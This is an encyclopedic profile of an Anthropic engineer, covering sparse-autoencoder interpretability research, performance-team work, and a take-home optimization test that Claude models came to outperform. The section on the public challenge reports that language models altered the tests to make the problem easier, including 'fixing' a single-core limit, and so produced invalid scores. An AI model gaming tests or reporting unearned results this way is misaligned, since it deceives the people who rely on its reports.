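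Hume called choosing how many features to look for an important unsolved problem. His team's loss curve had a clear bend that helped with this choice on artificial data, but they had found no such bend on real data. He liked Conjecture's methods for estimating the number, several of which Anthropic had not tried. He also asked how Conjecture had chosen the autoencoder's starting weights, because his team used a different method similar to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most.

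The comment shows that Anthropic was already working on sparse autoencoders when Conjecture published its post. That fits a Conjecture researcher's later estimate that the post had probably sped up this line of work by 0.1 to 4 months.

### From 512 neurons to 4,096 features

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported training autoencoders of several sizes on 8 billion samples of activations from the 512 neurons of a single-layer language model. The main run split these activations into 4,096 features, eight times the number of neurons. Some features responded to Arabic script or DNA sequences. Others were narrow, such as one for the word "the" in physics texts and another for "the" in mathematics.

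The team found no satisfactory single measure of success, so it relied partly on people and language models to judge whether features made sense. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, applied the method to another one-layer model and could interpret many of the features. But more than half were active on fewer than one in 10,000 inputs, and nearly all of these detected the same direction, which he could not interpret.

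Besides the early leadership, the contribution statement credits Hume as one of four people who built and maintained the basic software framework for dictionary learning, and as one of many authors who ran early experiments on toy problems and small image networks.

Hume had moved to performance work by the time *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, though roughly 65 per cent of them never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or parts of words). The paper credits Hume as one of eight people who found features relevant to safety, including ones for deception, bias and insecure code. The team warned against reading too much into these features, since a model can represent lying without lying.

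### Later assessments

Sparse autoencoders remained in use in 2025, but researchers disagreed about their value. Anthropic's January 2025 *Circuits Updates* included new techniques for training them. OpenAI's *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) described them as a promising way to extract interpretable features.

Much of the dispute concerns steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations. AxBench, a benchmark, found that even simple methods steered models better than sparse autoencoders did. According to *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford web page, a later paper reported that autoencoders can beat those simple methods.

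Steering tests control, but the original aim was a complete list of features. EleutherAI, a research group, provided more direct evidence on that aim when it compared autoencoders with about 131,000 features each and found that more than 30 per cent of the features in one had no match in another. If two autoencoders trained on the same model produce different lists, at least one list is incomplete or includes features that the model does not use.

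## Leading performance optimization at Anthropic, 2023 to 2026

Hume had moved from interpretability to performance work by November 2023. Anthropic was then preparing to train Claude 3 Opus and spending considerably more on accelerators than before, but had too few engineers to use them well, Hume recalls in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026). He posted on Twitter asking performance engineers to email the company. The next month he wrote on his blog, thume.ca, that he led the performance optimization team, which had about five specialists.

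The exact date of the move is unclear. Hume's online résumé doesn't settle it, since it still listed interpretability as his current work in November 2025. Anthropic called him "a lead" on the team in January 2026, and in August his homepage described him as running "a performance optimization team". Neither phrase makes clear whether he shares the leadership, though *Anthropic has to keep revising its technical interview test* (Brandom, 2026) calls him the team lead.

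### Kernels for three kinds of chip

Much of the team's work is on kernels, the programs that do a model's heavy arithmetic on an accelerator. In December 2023 Hume expected to optimize them for GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. He liked the last two because their simpler designs make optimization something like a puzzle about counting clock cycles, a chip's basic time steps. They also have excellent tracing tools. Few engineers knew these chips, so he looked for people with other low-level experience who were willing to learn.

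Hume planned to do much of the optimization with software that automatically rewrites a model's code into a faster form, as a compiler does. It could be simpler than a general compiler because it only had to handle the model designs that Anthropic used. The same approach would divide the computation between machines, within each machine and within each chip. His team also worked with researchers to find designs that would both learn well and run fast.

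### Following a million packets a second

Hume's most detailed public example of his work at Anthropic is an investigation into why network messages occasionally took far longer than usual to send. He used eBPF, a Linux feature for attaching small programs to points inside the operating system, to record every network packet. The tracer handled a million packets a second with no noticeable slowdown.

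He also needed to know what a Python program was doing when each packet passed, so he made the program send Linux a request that was certain to fail. Python's `os.access` function normally checks whether a program may use a file. Hume called it with an event name in place of the file name and an invalid code for the type of access. Linux rejected the request at once, but the tracer still recorded the event. Each call took about 700 nanoseconds, not much longer than recording an event with Perfetto's own C++ library.

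The traces soon grew too large for Perfetto's viewer, so Hume wrote a filter in C that kept only the packets around an unusually slow send, much as magic-trace keeps only the moments before a trigger. In one trace, a slow send occurred when packets on one of the network card's queues began to leave with larger gaps between them. That narrowed the search to a single queue, though he did not report the underlying cause. He began building a general tool from these methods but spent only a week on it because other work was more important.

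### His reasons for working at Anthropic

Hume gave his reasons in a recruitment notice at the end of the same December 2023 article. He wrote that AI was improving so fast that he could not rule out it matching people at nearly all jobs within a decade, which would be "the biggest event in history". He thought that Anthropic had the world's best teams for interpretability, AI policy and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), and that performance work was the best use of his "comparative advantage" in helping them. Efficient code gives the company more capable models, which its alignment researchers can study and its policy staff can draw on.

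Hume was trying to attract applicants, so he had a reason to present the company favourably. But he had also spent more than a year on interpretability, so he had first-hand knowledge of some of the work he wanted to support.

The main objection to this work is that faster training also speeds up the risky technology. If Hume's team makes a training run cheaper, Anthropic can spend the savings on safety experiments or on a stronger model, and competition with other companies favours the stronger model. There is a precedent at OpenAI, where in about 2019 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and other safety researchers trained larger language models, partly to get models that could discuss human values. Their work also supported scaling laws, which predict how models improve with more data and computing, and which encouraged companies to build bigger models.

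Safety-minded people who join AI companies often reply that others would build powerful AI anyway. They think it is better for the leading companies to be ones that worry about the risks, because those companies can study the strongest models and influence policy. Both the objection and this reply apply to Hume's work, though neither was written about him.

Hume's account weakens the reply. He wrote that each of the five specialists was making "an immense contribution". If so, Anthropic's models would have been weaker or later without them, and the team did change the pace of at least one leading company. His argument then depends on whether Anthropic's safety and policy work does more good than this acceleration does harm. He said he believed that work helps but did not compare the two effects.

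Fortune (2026) reported in September that an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Hume stayed, but in July he had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by 1,134 employees of AI companies. A copy of the signatory list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) includes his name and employer, along with those of Amodei and hundreds of other Anthropic staff.

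The signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Asking for the means to slow development is a smaller request than asking for an immediate slowdown, and it does not conflict with Hume's job. He did, however, support giving governments a way to restrain the kind of progress his team speeds up.

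### A hiring test on an imaginary chip

Hume's Twitter post attracted more promising candidates than his colleagues had time to interview. He spent two weeks designing a take-home test, which candidates had four hours to complete on their own computers. They could use AI tools, as they would at work. Hume wanted the task to resemble the job without requiring machine learning experience, and to offer enough possible improvements that one lucky idea would not decide the result.

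Candidates received a slow program for an accelerator that existed only as a simulator, which Hume had written in Python. They had to make the program finish in as few clock cycles as possible, using four features common in real accelerators:

- Scratchpad memory, a small, fast store whose contents the program has to manage itself.
- Packed instructions, each holding several operations that run in the same cycle.
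- Vector operations, which process eight numbers at once.
- Several cores, which can share the work.

A Perfetto timeline displayed every instruction and updated as candidates changed their code.

The program moves 256 items down a branching tree for 16 rounds. In each round, it looks up the value at each item's current position and uses it to calculate which branch the item takes next. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, a February 2026 article by an independent engineer, explains why this is hard to speed up. One lookup per item per round adds up to 4,096 loads, and the machine can do only two loads per cycle, so a program that performs every lookup needs at least 2,048 cycles.

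The program can get around this limit by avoiding lookups near the top of the tree, where there are few positions. At the top, all the items use the same value, so the program can load it once. The next level has two possible values. The program can load both in advance and pick the right ones for a whole group with one operation. A level with four values takes three such operations per group and a level with eight takes seven, so further down, picking becomes slower than loading.

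The engineer found that a program could usefully replace more than 280 of the 512 lookups. That leaves fewer than 232, whose loads take under 928 cycles. The program could therefore finish in under 1,000 cycles, but only if it also keeps the machine's other units busy in almost every cycle. He thought the test was an acceptable proxy for a compiler engineer's work, although it leaves out familiar difficulties such as instructions that take several cycles to finish.

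About 1,000 people took the original test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of the team. The best scorer from the Twitter group started in early February 2024 and soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's strongest engineers came straight from undergraduate study. These examples support Hume's view that the test worked, but they include only people who passed, so they can't show how many good engineers failed it.

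### How Claude overtook the candidates

In 2023, Hume based an interview question on an obscure problem from his work because Claude could answer the team's existing questions. Claude 3 Opus later solved the first part of the new question, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the second.

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates for the take-home test would have scored higher by handing everything to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost every human solution from the four-hour test. He found the point where the model began to struggle and started version 2 there. The new starting program took 18,532 cycles, about an eighth of the original number, according to the public release notes (Anthropic, 2026). Hume removed the machine's multiple cores, which Claude already handled well, and added other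 features. He also cut the limit to two hours, because candidates had trouble finding four free hours and this was delaying hiring by weeks.

Version 2 lasted several months. Hume then watched an unreleased Claude Opus 4.5 reach the passing score in under an hour. It stopped there because it wrongly concluded, as most people did, that memory speed made further progress impossible. Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, and it found a way past the obstacle. After two hours it had matched the best score a human had achieved in that time. The comparison was uneven because Claude had received a hint and the human had relied heavily on Claude 4.

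Anthropic also ran its models in a test-time compute harness, software that lets a model spend more computing on a problem. Hume published these scores for version 2 in January 2026:

| Cycles | Model | Time and method |
|---|---|---|
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in the harness |
| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 | A casual Claude Code session, about equal to the best human score in 2 hours |
| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours in the harness |
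| 1,548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than 2 hours in the harness |
| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness |

Opus 4's score is just above the 2,048 cycles that a program needs if it performs every lookup. All later scores are below 2,048, so those programs must have avoided some lookups. Extra time helped less, improving Opus 4.5's score by only 6 per cent between 2 hours and 11.5 hours.

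Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) says that the model beat every human candidate within two hours when it made several attempts and selected from them. A footnote adds that without a time limit it "matched the best-ever human candidate". That seems to contradict Hume, who wrote two months later that the fastest human solution was far ahead of Claude's. The footnote probably compares Claude with the best score in the two-hour test, as the 1,790-cycle entry does, while Hume included people who kept working after the time limit.

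### Two attempts at a replacement

Some colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. Hume disliked this because a ban would be hard to enforce and because engineers use AI at work. Others proposed accepting only candidates who did much better than Claude did alone. Hume feared that candidates would fall behind Claude, since people often spent half of the two hours understanding the problem. He also feared that the best strategy might be to just watch Claude work.

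Hume based his first new problem on one of his harder optimizations at Anthropic, which was to transpose data on a TPU (turn rows into columns) without causing bank conflicts. Fast memory is often divided into banks that can each serve only one request at a time. If a table has four columns and each column is in its own bank, the chip can read a row in one step but needs four steps to read a column. One common fix is to shift each row one place further than the row above, so that the values in a column fall in different banks.

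Opus 4.5 avoided the problem by reorganising the whole calculation so that the data no longer needed transposing. Hume had not thought of this, and it would not have worked in the real case, so he changed the problem to rule it out. Claude fell short of the best solution to the new version at first, but found it when he gave it more time to think. Hume decided that he had chosen a bad problem, because many engineers have struggled with transposition and bank conflicts, which gave Claude plenty of examples to learn from.

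For the next attempt he looked for something unfamiliar and drew on the programming games of the developer Zachtronics. In one, *Shenzhen I/O*, a chip holds only about ten instructions and can store one or two values, so players have to find odd places to keep information. For example, a program with no memory left can record which of two events occurred by continuing from a different line of code after each.

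Hume wrote a set of puzzles with a similarly tiny instruction set, in which candidates try to use as few instructions as possible. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tested it on. His colleagues, who knew the puzzles less well than he did, could still beat the model on the full set. He deliberately supplied no debugging tools, so candidates have to decide whether to build some themselves or have an AI model build them.

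Early scores matched the quality of candidates' previous work, and one of Hume's most capable colleagues outscored every candidate. Hume regretted that the puzzles were less like the job, and wrote that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have." He tested the puzzles against Opus 4.5, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

### Do people still win with unlimited time?

Anthropic released the original test in January 2026 and invited anyone who got below 1,487 cycles to apply for a job. Hume wrote that human experts still had the advantage when they had enough time. Anthropic said the best human score was "substantially better" than Claude's 1,363 cycles but did not publish the number.

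None of the first day's entries below 1,300 cycles was valid, because in each a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. In one kind of cheat, a model noticed that the simulator supported several cores, treated the setting that limited it to one core as a bug and "fixed" it.

*I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026), a blog post from 9 February, describes a fairly simple solution that takes 1,218 cycles, far fewer than Claude's published best, which supported Hume's claim. In April, Qu, Zheng and colleagues reported in *CORAL* (2026) that a single agent running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 1,350 cycles, while four agents that shared notes and earlier solutions reached 1,103. An older search method using the same model reached only 2,740, so how people set up a model can greatly affect its results.

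The investment firm Paradigm hosts a public contest based on the test. By July, a four-hour run of Claude Fable 5 had reached 999 cycles, according to Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1,378 cycles after three hours, and the Chinese model GLM 5.2 reached 1,404 after 48 hours. Paradigm warns that these are single runs that others may not be able to repeat. To prevent cheating, it runs contest entries on its own simulator and counts the worst result from nine random inputs. By October, the contest had 650 players and 11,757 runs, according to Paradigm's list of challenges.

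Fable 5's program takes 27 per cent fewer cycles than the Claude result Hume used for comparison. The model may have benefited from public explanations of the test, which had been available for months. The best human solution could still be faster, since *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* had described totals below 1,000 as possible in February. But without Anthropic's undisclosed figure, the public scores no longer support the claim that people keep a large lead when they have unlimited time.

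### What engineers still do

In January 2026 Hume wrote that his team still had plenty to do, but that the work had shifted towards difficult debugging, system design and performance analysis. Engineers also worked out how to check that systems were correct and made Claude's code simpler and more elegant. He found these skills hard to test objectively in a short exercise. The invalid entries to the public challenge show why checking matters, because a model could report an excellent score for a program that had not solved the problem.

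Later evidence supports his account of the shift away from writing code. In May 2026, a University of Washington team won a first, a second and a third prize in a GPU kernel contest with 245 submissions. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* that coding agents wrote every line of the team's kernels.

Agents do not yet match experts on every kernel. *KernelShift*, published in November 2026, compares their code with existing expert code on 79 kernels for Arm processors. The agents did best where the expert code was weak. On one kernel, the existing version was only 1.3 times as fast as a basic program without vector operations, and the agents typically made it six times faster. On two demanding types of kernel, experts had already achieved 25 to 29 times the basic speed, and the agents reached only 57 to 69 per cent of the experts'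 speed. The agents also rarely inspected the compiled machine code, which human experts often do when designing advanced kernels.
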